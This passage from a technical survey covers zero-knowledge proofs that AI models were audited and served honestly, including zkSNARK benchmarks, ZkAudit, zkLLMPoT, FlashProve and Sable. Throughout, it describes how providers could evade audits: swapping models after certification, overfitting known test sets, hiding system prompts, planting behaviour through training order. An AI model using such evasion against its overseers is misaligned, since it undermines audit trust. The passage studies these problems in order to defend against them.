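South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, demonstrated this for many kinds of model. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that somebody ran a computation correctly on hidden inputs. The prover sends it as a single file, so verifiers can check it whenever they like without talking to the prover. The provider publishes three things:

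(Π, H(W), score),

where H(W) is a hash of the weights W, the score is the model's result on a public benchmark, and Π is the proof that weights with this hash produced it. The provider can run the test itself, because the proof replaces trust in whoever ran it.

The system works in four steps:

1. The provider converts the model into a circuit, a fixed list of additions, multiplications and table look-ups that make up one run of the model. This also produces a large key for making proofs and a small one for checking them.
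2. The provider runs the model on the benchmark in the ordinary way and records each input and output.
3. For each recorded pair, the provider proves that the hidden weights turn this input into this output. It then bundles the proofs.
4. Later, a user who doubts a reply can ask for the same kind of proof about that reply, and compare the hash in it with the published one.

In step 3 the provider chooses how much to reveal. The simplest bundle reveals the model's answer to every benchmark question. Competitors could use the answers to train a copy, but outsiders could look for problems the provider never mentioned, such as poor accuracy on some groups in a face-recognition model that does well on average. Alternatively, the provider can add a proof of the score calculation and reveal only the score. This takes more computation and hides the pattern of mistakes.

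South and colleagues tested the system without GPUs on models ranging from a regression with about 30 parameters to a small language model. The table lists the resources required for a single proof for five of these models.

| Model | Parameters | Operations per run | Time to prove | Size of proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple digit recogniser | 3,600 | 3,500 | 0.3 s | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 68,600 | 3.1 s | 390 MB |
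| LSTM (an older type of sequence model) | 29,000 | 950,000 | 35 s | 4.1 GB |
| Face generator | 1,065,000 | 12.6 million | 142 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT (language model) | 250,000 | 51.4 million | 2,781 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. The face generator has four times as many parameters as nanoGPT, but its proof took a twentieth of the time. Checking a proof never took more than three seconds.

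For nanoGPT, proving one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would need 77 hours of proving, although the provider could make the proofs in parallel.

The proof reveals the model's general architecture but not its weights. It covers a copy of the model with rounded numbers, whose outputs can differ from the original's by a few percent. South and colleagues acknowledged a more basic problem, which is that a provider could train a bad model to do well on the chosen benchmark, serve that same model to everyone, and pass every check.

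### Proving the training as well

A benchmark score measures what the weights do but doesn't show where they came from, so a photographer who suspects that a company trained on her pictures needs a proof about the training data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, a system that can provide one.

The provider commits to every training example and publishes the commitments. Public random numbers then determine the order of the examples in training, because a trainer who could choose the order might use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. For each training step, the provider proves that it updated the weights correctly. At the end it commits to the final weights, using a hash that includes a random number. Together these proofs establish that the committed weights came from training on the committed data.

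Anyone can then propose an audit function F, a program that takes the data and weights as input. The provider runs F and publishes the output, along with a proof that it ran F on the data and weights it had committed to. In principle F can be any program, including one that prints the training data, so the provider has to approve it before running it.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on a small film recommender and on versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with up to 3.5 million parameters. Proving one training step on one image took 47 to 328 seconds, depending on how precisely the circuit represented numbers. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, the image models lost at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training.

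They estimated the cost of several audits at cloud-computing prices:

- For $0.42, a user could find out how highly the recommender ranks a film, to within 5 percentage points, and so whether a site is hiding it. Narrowing this to 1 point raised the price to $10.59, because the sample grew from 600 films to about 15,000.
- For $108, a copyright holder could have 1,020 training images compared with their own work.
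- For $8,456, an auditor could have the recommender trained twice, with something changed the second time, to see how the change affected its recommendations.

By comparison, they put the average financial audit of a company in the S&P 500 at $13 million.

ZkAudit also reveals the architecture. More seriously, it doesn't protect against manipulated training data, since it proves only that the provider trained correctly on the data it committed to. The copyright audit also misses the pictures that the starting model learned from, because the image experiments fine-tuned existing models and the proof covers only the pictures used for fine-tuning.

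### From the committed model to the running service

With either system, the provider could pass the audit and then serve customers a different model. South and colleagues compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. A vendor might fine-tune a model for safety, report its good safety results, then serve the version without that fine-tuning because it performs better.

They address this with the challenge in step 4. A proof takes far more computation than the reply it covers, so they suggest that the provider answer immediately and prove the reply later, only if someone asks. If users choose which replies to challenge at random, a provider can't tell in advance which substitutions will go unchallenged.

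Suppose users challenge a random 1% of all replies, and 300 replies came from another model. Each of those 300 escapes a challenge with probability 0.99, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That chance is the same however many other replies there are, but more replies require more proofs. Challenging 1% of a million replies means making 10,000 proofs. Random challenges are much less likely to catch rare substitutions. If only 30 replies came from the other model, the chance of missing them all would be 74%.

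The calculation assumes that every substituted reply fails its challenge, which isn't guaranteed. As South and colleagues point out, a later proof shows that the provider has the committed model and that this model can produce the reply, but not that it served the reply at the time. When the task is to approve or reject an application, two models will often agree. If half of the 300 substituted replies matched the committed model's, only 150 could fail, and the chance of missing them all would rise to 22%. Long texts rarely match by accident, but a challenge has to tolerate small differences between the served model and the rounded copy in the proof, and that tolerance may let a slightly compressed model through.

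South and colleagues suggest that users pay for the proof each time they challenge a provider, and receive a reward if the provider fails. If a proof costs c and a challenge exposes a substitution with probability p, a reward of c/p lets the user break even on average. If a proof costs $1 and one reply in 50 is substituted, the reward would be $50. But users who challenge an honest provider always lose money, because it never pays a reward.

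Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, measured what sampling saves. They built ZKMLOps, an auditing workflow that runs on top of existing proof systems. Their smallest model, with 110 parameters, took 4.7 microseconds to answer and 594 milliseconds to answer with a proof, which is about 126,000 times as long. When they proved one reply in 100, the average fell to 5.7 milliseconds, still about 1,200 times the cost of answering without proofs. (They also reported figures for one reply in 1,000, but each run had only 300 requests and would usually have contained no proof at all.)

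In one example, a bank must show an auditor that its approved model produced its credit scores. The bank commits to a bundle containing the circuit, the weights and the lookup tables. Any change to the bundle, even a recalibration, invalidates the earlier proofs. The proof also ties each input to an approved list, so the bank can't substitute easier cases.

The models in these tests had between 110 and 3.5 million parameters, and proofs took between 0.4 and 7.9 seconds on a desktop computer. The five largest models were image classifiers. Their proofs all took almost the same time, although the largest classifier does 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the software had padded all five circuits to the same size. This is hard to reconcile with the results of South and colleagues, who used the same toolkit and found that the resources needed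 for a proof grow in proportion to the number of operations. The 7.9-second maximum is therefore an unreliable basis for predicting proof times for larger models.

The proofs cover only the committed bundle, not the running service. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the "deployment integrity gap" and list three ways to close it: hardware attestation of the running service, signed logs of the files each server loads, and a chain of hashes over every question and answer. A hash chain prevents the company from rewriting its records once it knows which replies an auditor has picked, but showing which model could have produced those replies still requires a proof.

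### zkLLMPoT: weights first, questions second

None of these systems handled a model near the size of a useful language model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) reported proving times for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Although the name stands for "zero-knowledge proof of training" for large language models, the system proves how well the finished weights score on a test, not how the model was trained. Proving the training would mean proving every step, and according to Liang and colleagues, an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per step for a network with only 10 million parameters.

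The protocol puts the test after the commitment:

1. The auditor chooses a scoring rule and a range of acceptable scores, and the trainer turns the rule and the model's architecture into a public circuit.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer calculates the score and proves that the committed weights produce it on those texts.

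The trainer can't adjust the weights to suit the texts, because the commitment fixed the weights before the trainer saw them.

The standard score is the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4 to the two correct next tokens, its loss is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. A model that predicted both with certainty would have a loss of zero. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which extra training on biomedical papers reduced the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor could use a difference like that to check whether a model that a company calls medical had medical training.

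Using the loss also means the proof takes much less computation. When the text already exists, a language model can calculate the probabilities for every token in it in one run, so one proof covers 512 tokens. In the nanoGPT experiment, the model had to generate the text, and each token needed a separate proof.

The auditor can use other scoring rules, such as the difference in loss between texts about two groups of people, or the probability that the model assigns to a particular refusal of a dangerous request. But a high probability for one refusal doesn't show what the model would write itself. Many safety audits examine what a model writes or does over a long task, and the proof would then have to cover all the text the model generates.

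The proof works backwards from the score. At each layer of the network, the trainer reduces a claim about the layer's output to one claim about its input and another about its weights. The auditor checks that each layer's input claim matches the previous layer's output claim. At the end, only claims about the auditor's own texts and about committed values are left, and the auditor can check both.

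Liang and colleagues report proving times on one GPU of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes longer, between 138 and 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the trainer does this only once per model. At the rates they report, the commitment for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour.

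These times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately, on synthetic data of the right dimensions, and added up the times for the operations they covered. They interpolated some of these times from measurements at other sizes. They haven't reported a complete audit of a real model, which would probably take longer.

### What a certificate should guarantee

In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, published in July 2026, Luck and colleagues asked what an auditor wants to learn from such a proof. The auditor wants to know whether the model makes few mistakes on a given kind of question, including those customers will ask in the future, but a proof about a fixed test shows only that it makes few mistakes on the questions in that test.

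Their definition of certification therefore covers the whole distribution of questions rather than one sample. A secure protocol must pass a model that has the required property on the distribution and reject one that clearly lacks it, except with a small, stated probability. It must also bind the provider to one model and reveal nothing about that model except that it has the property.

Many earlier systems don't meet this definition, because a model can score over 99% on audit data its provider knew in advance and under 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published systems and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. The proofs in these systems are cryptographically valid, as they stress, but prove something weaker than the auditor needs. Adding a proof of correct training doesn't solve the problem, which is consistent with ZkAudit's stated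 limit on manipulated data.

The remedy is to make the test data independent of both the model and its training data. Luck and colleagues call their template commit-sample-prove, and it follows the same order as zkLLMPoT. The provider commits to the model, the auditor draws a fresh random sample of questions, and the provider proves that the committed model does well enough on the sample. The template works with any secure commitment scheme and any suitable zero-knowledge proof. For example, an older system for proving the accuracy of decision trees fits it with little change.

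For accuracy, the guarantee is easy to calculate. Let t be the highest error rate the auditor wants to allow, n the number of questions and δ a margin for sampling error. The auditor accepts the model if its error rate on the sample is at most t + δ. Then

- a model whose true error rate is at most t fails with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and
- a model whose true error rate is above t + 2δ passes with probability at most 2e^(−2nδ²), apart from the tiny chance of cheating the cryptography.

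With t = 5%, δ = 2% and n = 10,000, the auditor accepts up to 7% mistakes in the sample. A model that errs at most 5% of the time will almost certainly pass, and one that errs more than 9% of the time will almost certainly fail. In either case, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. The theorem gives no guarantee for error rates between 5% and 9%. Halving the margin to 1% requires 40,000 questions for the same bound.

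With only 1,000 questions, the margin would have to be about 6.3% to keep the same confidence. A certificate for a model with a claimed error rate of 5% would then show only that the true rate is below about 18%. The formula overestimates the margin, so a more exact calculation would lower both figures somewhat.

The formula holds for a model that doesn't depend on the sample, so the provider must commit to the model before the sample is drawn. The security proof resembles the one for Feige–Fiat–Shamir. An extractor recovers a model from a provider who passes the audit, then rewinds the provider and repeats the audit with new questions. If the recovered model does badly on the new questions while the provider keeps passing, the provider must be using a different model for each sample. The provider would then have to open one commitment in two ways, which a secure commitment scheme rules out.

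### The supply of fresh questions

Proving results for a large sample takes a lot of computation. If each question needs one of zkLLMPoT's 512-token proofs, 10,000 questions would take five to seven days on one GPU for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and about 15 days for the one with 13 billion. An auditor with more GPUs could finish sooner, so this seems practical for an important audit.

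Finding the questions may be harder. The provider normally sees them during the audit and could prepare its next model for them, so each new version needs a new set. South and colleagues had suggested that a regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet and use it as a gold standard. If Luck and colleagues are right, such a benchmark is no longer secret from a provider that has taken the test.

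Luck and colleagues name three alternatives. Auditors can keep collecting new data, test the model continuously on questions from real users, or use secure multiparty computation. In the third option, the auditor and provider run a calculation together without showing each other their inputs, so the provider never sees the questions. Luck and colleagues leave a detailed comparison of these options to later work.

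Committing to the weights before the test isn't enough if the test text was already available during training. Suppose an auditor using zkLLMPoT waits for the commitment and then picks well-known articles from the web. The trainer can no longer change the weights, but the model may have learned those articles during training. Its loss on them would then be lower than on unfamiliar text, and the score would be misleading even if the trainer had done nothing dishonest.

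The stated probability of error also applies to only one audit at a time. Meta had 43 private models on LMArena's leaderboards. If a provider submitted that many models for audit and all of them deserved to fail, the chance that at least one would pass could be as high as 3%, even with a fresh set of 10,000 questions for each. A certificate is more convincing if the auditor also reports how many models the provider submitted.

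Some properties don't fit the template. Differential privacy, a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, depends on how the provider trained the model, so the auditor can't establish it by sampling questions. Luck and colleagues leave this case open. The certificate also covers only the kind of questions the auditor sampled. For example, a model that passed a test of medical questions in English isn't certified for legal questions or for questions in Portuguese.

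In Luck and colleagues' insurance example, if the company knew the test cases before it committed to its model, the possession, audit and reply claims could all be true and the model might still refuse most of the payments it should approve. Proof that the deployed model is the audited one is useful only to the extent that the audit is sound.

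## FlashProve and other proofs that a reply came from committed weights

An audit certificate covers only the questions that the auditor asked. When a customer gets a reply a week later, the provider needs a separate proof that the committed weights produced it from the customer's prompt. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge proofs of inference as thousands of times slower than running the model. FlashProve, which Anthropic presented on 2 November, proves runs of a 400-billion-parameter model using about 70 to 95 times the GPU time of an ordinary run. By default, each proof certifies only one token of a reply.

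### From a reply to a set of equations

After the provider commits to its weights, the model answers a prompt as usual. To make the proof, the provider runs the model once over the prompt and the finished reply together, as in zkLLMPoT, and records every intermediate number. Cryptographers call these numbers the trace. The provider must show that each number in the trace follows from earlier ones and from the committed weights.

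Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, which computes long sums of inputs multiplied by weights. Each sum gives an equation that the trace must satisfy. The proof treats these as equations over a finite field, here the integers modulo a prime. Each equation either holds exactly or fails, and a verifier can test it with algebra.

Models normally use floating-point numbers, which don't satisfy exact equations because the computer rounds after almost every operation. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that the results can even depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Designers therefore replace the model with an integer version that always rounds by fixed rules.

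They also have to prevent sums from wrapping around. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9, so a prover could satisfy the equation by claiming a sum of 9 when the real sum is 110. Sable, a system from MoonMath.ai, uses a prime of about 2³¹ and keeps the sums in each layer below 2²⁹. Its proof includes limits on the size of the numbers that go into them.

### Sumcheck with two variables

The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, lets a verifier check a long sum without adding it up. zkLLM and Sable both use it.

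Suppose part of a model has four inputs, 1, 3, 2 and 4, and four weights, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The prover claims that

1×2 + 3×3 + 2×4 + 4×5 = 39.

Two bits, x and y, can label the four positions in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (1,1). Two short formulas then give the inputs and the weights:

A(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y and W(x, y) = 2 + x + 2y.

At (1,0), for instance, A is 3 and W is 3, which are the second input and the second weight. The claim is now that A × W, added up over the four positions, equals 39. With all arithmetic modulo 101, the two sides proceed as follows:

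1. The prover adds up A × W over y only and sends the resulting formula in x, which is 4x² + 15x + 10. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 10 and 29, add up to 39.
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. The formula gives 185, which is 84 modulo 101. The prover now has to show that A(5, y) × W(5, y), added up over y = 0 and y = 1, is 84.
3. The prover sends the formula for that product, 2y² + 29y + 77. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 77 and 108, add up to 84 modulo 101.
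4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 3. The formula gives 182, which is 81 modulo 101. The verifier then checks this against A(5, 3) = 14 and W(5, 3) = 13, and 14 × 13 is indeed 182.

If the prover had claimed 40, its first formula would have been false, because the values at 0 and 1 would have had to add up to 40. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so unless the verifier picks one of those points, the prover enters the next round with another false claim. The chance of escaping detection is at most 2/101 per round, or 4/101 in total. Real systems use much larger fields. Sable draws the random values for its sumchecks from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

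The exchange saves no work with four products, but a sum of a million products needs only 20 rounds, because 20 bits are enough to label a million positions. At the end, the verifier needs one value for the inputs and one for the weights, which are 14 and 13 in the four-product example. The 14 then becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the next sumcheck has to prove. As in zkLLMPoT, the proof works backwards until it reaches the prompt, which the verifier already has.

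The prover also has to show that the committed weights give 13 at the point (5, 3). In Sable, the prover doubles the length of the list of weights with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different lists differ in at least half of their positions, so a few random checks are likely to detect a substitution. The prover then puts the encoded list into a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in groups, then hashes the hashes, until only one or a few short values remain. It can later reveal any entry along with the few hashes that connect it to the top. Further random challenges connect these entries to the 13.

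### Tables for the steps that are not sums

A language model also uses functions such as the exponential, which helps turn its scores into probabilities. Sums and products can't express these functions exactly. The designers therefore list the permitted inputs and their rounded outputs in a public table, and the prover shows that every input-output pair in the trace appears in the table.

Sable uses a method called LogUp for this. It first turns each input-output pair into one number. Suppose the table then contains 2, 5 and 7, and the prover used 5 twice and 2 once. For every number Z that doesn't make a denominator zero,

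1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) = 2/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 2) + 0/(Z − 7).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup. The right side has one for each table entry, with a numerator that counts how often the prover used that entry. If the prover had used 6, which isn't in the table, no fraction on the right could match 1/(Z − 6), and the two sides would differ for almost every Z. The verifier tests one random Z and uses repeated sumchecks to check that the fractions were added correctly.

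LogUp works only if the number of lookups is smaller than the prime p, because p copies of the same wrong fraction add up to zero modulo p. Sable makes about 108 billion lookups to prove 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, but its prime is about 2 billion. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into 103 groups and tests each group separately.

The prover generates all of these random challenges itself, using the Fiat–Shamir transform.

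### zkLLM and zkGPT

zkLLM, which Haochen Sun and colleagues published in 2024, combined sumcheck for the matrix products, lookup tables for the other functions and a separate method for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. Its largest test was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. According to Solberg, proving 2,048 tokens took 803 seconds on an A100 GPU, after 986 seconds to commit to the weights once. The proof keeps the weights hidden.

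*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) targets smaller models. It proved inference for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core CPU, and it also hides the weights. Neither system specifies exactly how the served model should round its numbers. Solberg objects that both approximate the non-linear functions without defining the integer model the provider is supposed to serve.

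Proofs for much larger models were possible but very slow. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures for VerInf, an earlier open-source system that its developers ran on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine. The proof was 93.6 GB, and checking it took 17.7 hours on 20 CPU cores.

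### FlashProve's speed and cost

FlashProve proves runs of the same Maverick model whose leaderboard version differed from its public release. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, which builds zero-knowledge proofs for blockchains, among the team. Anthropic released the code as a research prototype, which Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) describes as "intermediate progress".

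Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it has many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. A token passes through about 16 billion of the 400 billion parameters, and the proving work depends mainly on those. The program also keeps the weights in the server's ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU as needed. One 80 GB H100 is therefore enough, although the server also needs 260 to 290 GB of ordinary memory.

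Making the commitment takes about 39 minutes, and each customer downloads about 6.5 MB for it once. The proof for one request is 18.78 MB (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A customer can check it without a GPU in 17 seconds using 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds using one. Requests can't be longer than 1,024 tokens, including the prompt.

The headline speed of about 110 tokens per second applies to batches of 24 requests. A batch takes about 221 seconds, or roughly nine seconds of GPU time per request. A request proved alone runs at 17 tokens per second, so it takes almost a minute. Batches of 64 reach 123 tokens per second, but according to the performance guide they are unreliable on an 80 GB card.

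Proving a batch takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running it through Maverick with vLLM, a common serving program. The ratio depends on how busy the servers are, and Razzaq gives a full range of about 70 to 95. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports almost the same range, 71 to 93, and specifies that the comparison is with prefill, the stage in which a model reads existing text. Writing new text is slower per token. In one of Solberg's tests with a different model, reading 4,096 tokens took 0.46 seconds, and writing 15 more took about 0.6 seconds. For a long reply, FlashProve therefore probably takes less than 70 times as much GPU time as reading the prompt and writing the reply.

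Proving every request would still be largely impractical for a provider. Proving even a random 1% of its requests would add GPU time equal to 70% to 95% of what prefill takes for all of them. This overhead may continue to fall. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, work over the past two years by Bing-Jyue Chen's group at the University of Illinois and others has made real-time proofs for frontier models plausible in the coming years.

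### What one FlashProve proof covers

The 110 tokens per second are tokens the model processes during proving, and the proof takes most of them as given. Under FlashProve's default policy, as Solberg describes it, a proof checks a single token. It shows that the committed model scores this token higher than any other to follow the text in the request. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding.

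Proving one token this way is weak evidence about which model wrote the whole reply. Almost any model would continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", for example. A cheaper model could have written the reply, and the proof would still be valid as long as the committed model would produce the same token at the position checked. If each token needed its own proof, checking every token of a 300-token reply would take about 46 minutes of GPU time and produce 5.6 GB of proofs.

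FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser test than greedy choice. Neither policy checks sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots normally use. FlashProve also doesn't check that a reply is complete. If a model wrote "This drug is safe for adults but not for children" and the provider cut the sentence after "adults", the shortened reply would still pass.

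The proof applies to an integer version of Maverick, which the researchers made from a third party's release with 4-bit weights. On two sets of text, the integer version's top choice differed from the original 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. The researchers didn't run it on any benchmark of useful tasks, so how much these differences matter to a user is unknown.

The FlashProve team proved the protocol's soundness and zero-knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. It also proved completeness, which means that a prover who follows the rules succeeds. These theorems cover the protocol, but the team only tested the C++ and CUDA software that runs it, so a programming error could still make the verifier accept a false proof. The theorems also don't show that the integer version behaves like the original model.

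### Sable covers whole replies, for open weights

Sable, also from November 2026, covers much more of a reply. It proves every generated token and the rule for where the reply ends, so a shortened reply would fail verification. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) also designed their system to prove every token of a reply.

Sable can check random sampling too. The customer sends a random number with the request, and both sides hash it together with the prompt, the commitment and the settings to get a seed. The seed determines every random choice the model makes, so the provider can't generate several replies and pick the one it likes. The provider could refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that gives a seed it likes, but the customer can count the refusals.

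Solberg tested Sable on the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B. Proving one sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and would cost about 6.4 cents at public rental prices. The proof takes up 134.8 MiB, and a single CPU core checks it in 19 seconds. Sable can handle up to 16,384 tokens, 16 times FlashProve's limit, and proving a sequence of that length took 398 seconds.

Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own serving program, which is slower than the usual ones. A proof takes about 90 times as long as computing them with SGLang, a widely used program, in 8-bit floating point. Sable's overhead is therefore not clearly lower than FlashProve's.

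FlashProve and Sable are both much faster than zkLLM. Proving time per token, per parameter used for that token, is 30 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve, and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. Part of the improvement comes from newer hardware. Sable did much worse on a mixture-of-experts model, at 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds, partly because attention and the commitment take the same work however few experts a token uses.

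Sable's main drawback is that it isn't zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen pieces of every encoded column of weights. A column has about 4.2 million pieces, and anyone who has half of them can calculate the rest. Solberg estimates that a customer could compute all the weights after about 19,000 proofs. That doesn't matter for a model whose weights are already public, but a company that used Sable with a closed model would eventually reveal its weights. Solberg plans to add a second proof around the first to hide the weights, and has built one component of it.

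FlashProve hides the weights, but each commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of 24 requests, or about 16.5 million requests. A single GPU would need nearly five years to prove that many, but a company with thousands of GPUs could do so quickly and would then have to publish a new commitment. Because the new commitment would also hide the weights, the auditor couldn't tell from it whether they had changed, and would need evidence linking it to the audited model.

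### Checking one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a protocol that takes milliseconds where earlier systems took minutes. It saves most of that time by leaving most of the computation unchecked.

The provider commits to the trace with a Merkle tree. The customer then picks one number in the output at random. The provider reveals it, along with all the numbers and weights that went into it, and the customer repeats that small calculation. Next the customer picks one of those inputs at random and checks it the same way, continuing back through the layers to the prompt.

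The researchers first considered checking single numbers from anywhere in the network, but in their experiments two models tended to differ only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. Checking a path through every layer avoids this and also ties the output to the real prompt, which the provider can't change.

The protocol relies on the observation that two neural networks with very different outputs must also differ internally. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, it detected a very different model every time. The researchers call this guarantee other-model soundness and describe it as relatively limited. A provider might instead run the wrong model and then construct a false trace to fit the checks. The researchers tried several natural ways of doing this and all of them failed, but they only conjecture that it is hard in general. A lightly compressed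 copy of the right model may also be too similar to detect.

The paper presents the protocol as suitable for audits with many questions, or for providers who would pay a penalty if caught. The protocol reveals parts of the weights and the trace, so its present form isn't suitable for closed models. The paper also describes an alternative in which two competing providers answer the same question. If they disagree and at least one is honest, a short series of questions finds the first step where they differ, and the customer has to check only that step.

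| System | Model | Proving time | Weights hidden? | What an accepted proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | Yes | The whole calculation, with approximated functions |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 21.8 s on a CPU | Yes | The whole calculation, with approximated functions |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Llama 2, 7 billion | Milliseconds | No | Probably not a very different model |
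| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion per token) | 9 s per 1,024-token request, in batches of 24 | Yes | By default, one greedy token of the integer version |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No | Every token of the integer version's reply, with sampling and stopping |

### The proved model and the served model

A provider that serves the original 16-bit Maverick but makes proofs with FlashProve's integer version would be using two slightly different models. If their top choices differ at 6.8% of positions, and these differences are independent, the chance that they agree on all 100 tokens of a 100-token reply is less than one in a thousand. An honest provider would therefore fail almost every exact check of a long reply. This may be why FlashProve's policy for whole replies uses a looser test.

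Solberg's solution serves the integer version itself, so the customer gets exactly the calculation that the proof covers. This reduces quality and speed somewhat. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The effect on actual tasks may be small, since the integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Sable's serving program took 1.86 seconds for a job that SGLang finished in about 1.1.

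The auditor would also have to test the integer version. If an auditor approves a 16-bit model and the provider then proves that replies came from a 4-bit integer copy, the proof covers a model the auditor never tested. The copy might answer dangerous requests that the original refuses, even if their benchmark scores differ little on average.

Song, an independent researcher, takes the opposite approach with FlashProve-Next and leaves the served model unchanged. The provider runs it in ordinary floating point and records the trace. The proof covers a random sample of the steps. For each sampled step, the prover uses the recorded inputs to show that the result is correct within a small margin for rounding. Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding differences don't build up through the network. In Song's tests of five models, about 3.8 million checks of honest runs produced no false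 alarms.

The guarantee is weaker, because the proof only limits how much of the computation can be wrong. At the default settings, a response can pass even if just under half of the computation falls outside the margin. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as long. Song's main test took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The zero-knowledge argument for this version of the prover is still incomplete.

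Song also points out a privacy problem with giving exact proofs for an integer version of the model while serving a different version. The provider sometimes can't produce a proof because the two versions disagree. Whether they disagree depends on hidden numbers inside the model, so a refusal reveals a little about those numbers. After enough questions, even rare refusals would give a customer information that zero-knowledge is supposed to protect.

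### System prompts, tools and filters

A company that runs a commercial chatbot usually inserts a system prompt, a set of instructions the customer doesn't see, before the customer's question. If the company kept the audited weights but added an instruction to recommend its own products, the chatbot could behave quite differently, and a proof about the weights alone would still be valid.

In Sable, the customer has to receive the complete text that the model read, including any system prompt. If the company keeps the system prompt secret, the proof covers a different text from the one the customer has, and the customer's software rejects it. FlashProve-Next allows a hidden system prompt, but the company has to commit to it in advance along with the weights. The customer can't read the prompt but can tell that the company hasn't changed it since publishing the commitment. An auditor could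 test the model with that prompt in place.

Tools add text to the model's input that no commitment can fix beforehand. If a chatbot searches the web, a proof can show that the committed model read the search result and wrote the reply, but not that the result was true. Song therefore excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee.

Many services also run other models alongside the main one. A filter may block a reply before the customer sees it, or a smaller model may summarize the main model's reasoning. Song excludes the output of these models from the first version of FlashProve-Next, but notes that each model could have its own commitment. Until then, a customer who receives a summary or a refusal may be reading text that didn't come from the audited weights.

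### Proofs of inference and limits on AI development

Anthropic hopes that proofs of inference could also help verify that companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Razzaq, a regulator could use them to confirm that hardware is serving customers. For this, a proof must show more than that a reply came from committed weights. The proof in FlashProve-Next shows that the provider has a valid trace, but Song notes that it doesn't show which GPU did the work. Hollow-LLM, published in July 2026, found that a valid proof of inference doesn't establish how much computation the provider did.

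## The assumptions inside today's proofs, starting with the Fiat–Shamir transform

A FlashProve or Sable proof is a file that a customer can check a week later without contacting the provider. Its checks use random challenges, such as the values 5 and 3 in the sumcheck example, which the provider computed with a hash function because no verifier was there to pick them. Fiat and Shamir introduced this step in 1986 to turn their identification scheme into a signature scheme, and most proof systems for AI models now depend on it. Some of these systems also depend on newer assumptions, which are more like the custom problems of the 1990s than like factoring.

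### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

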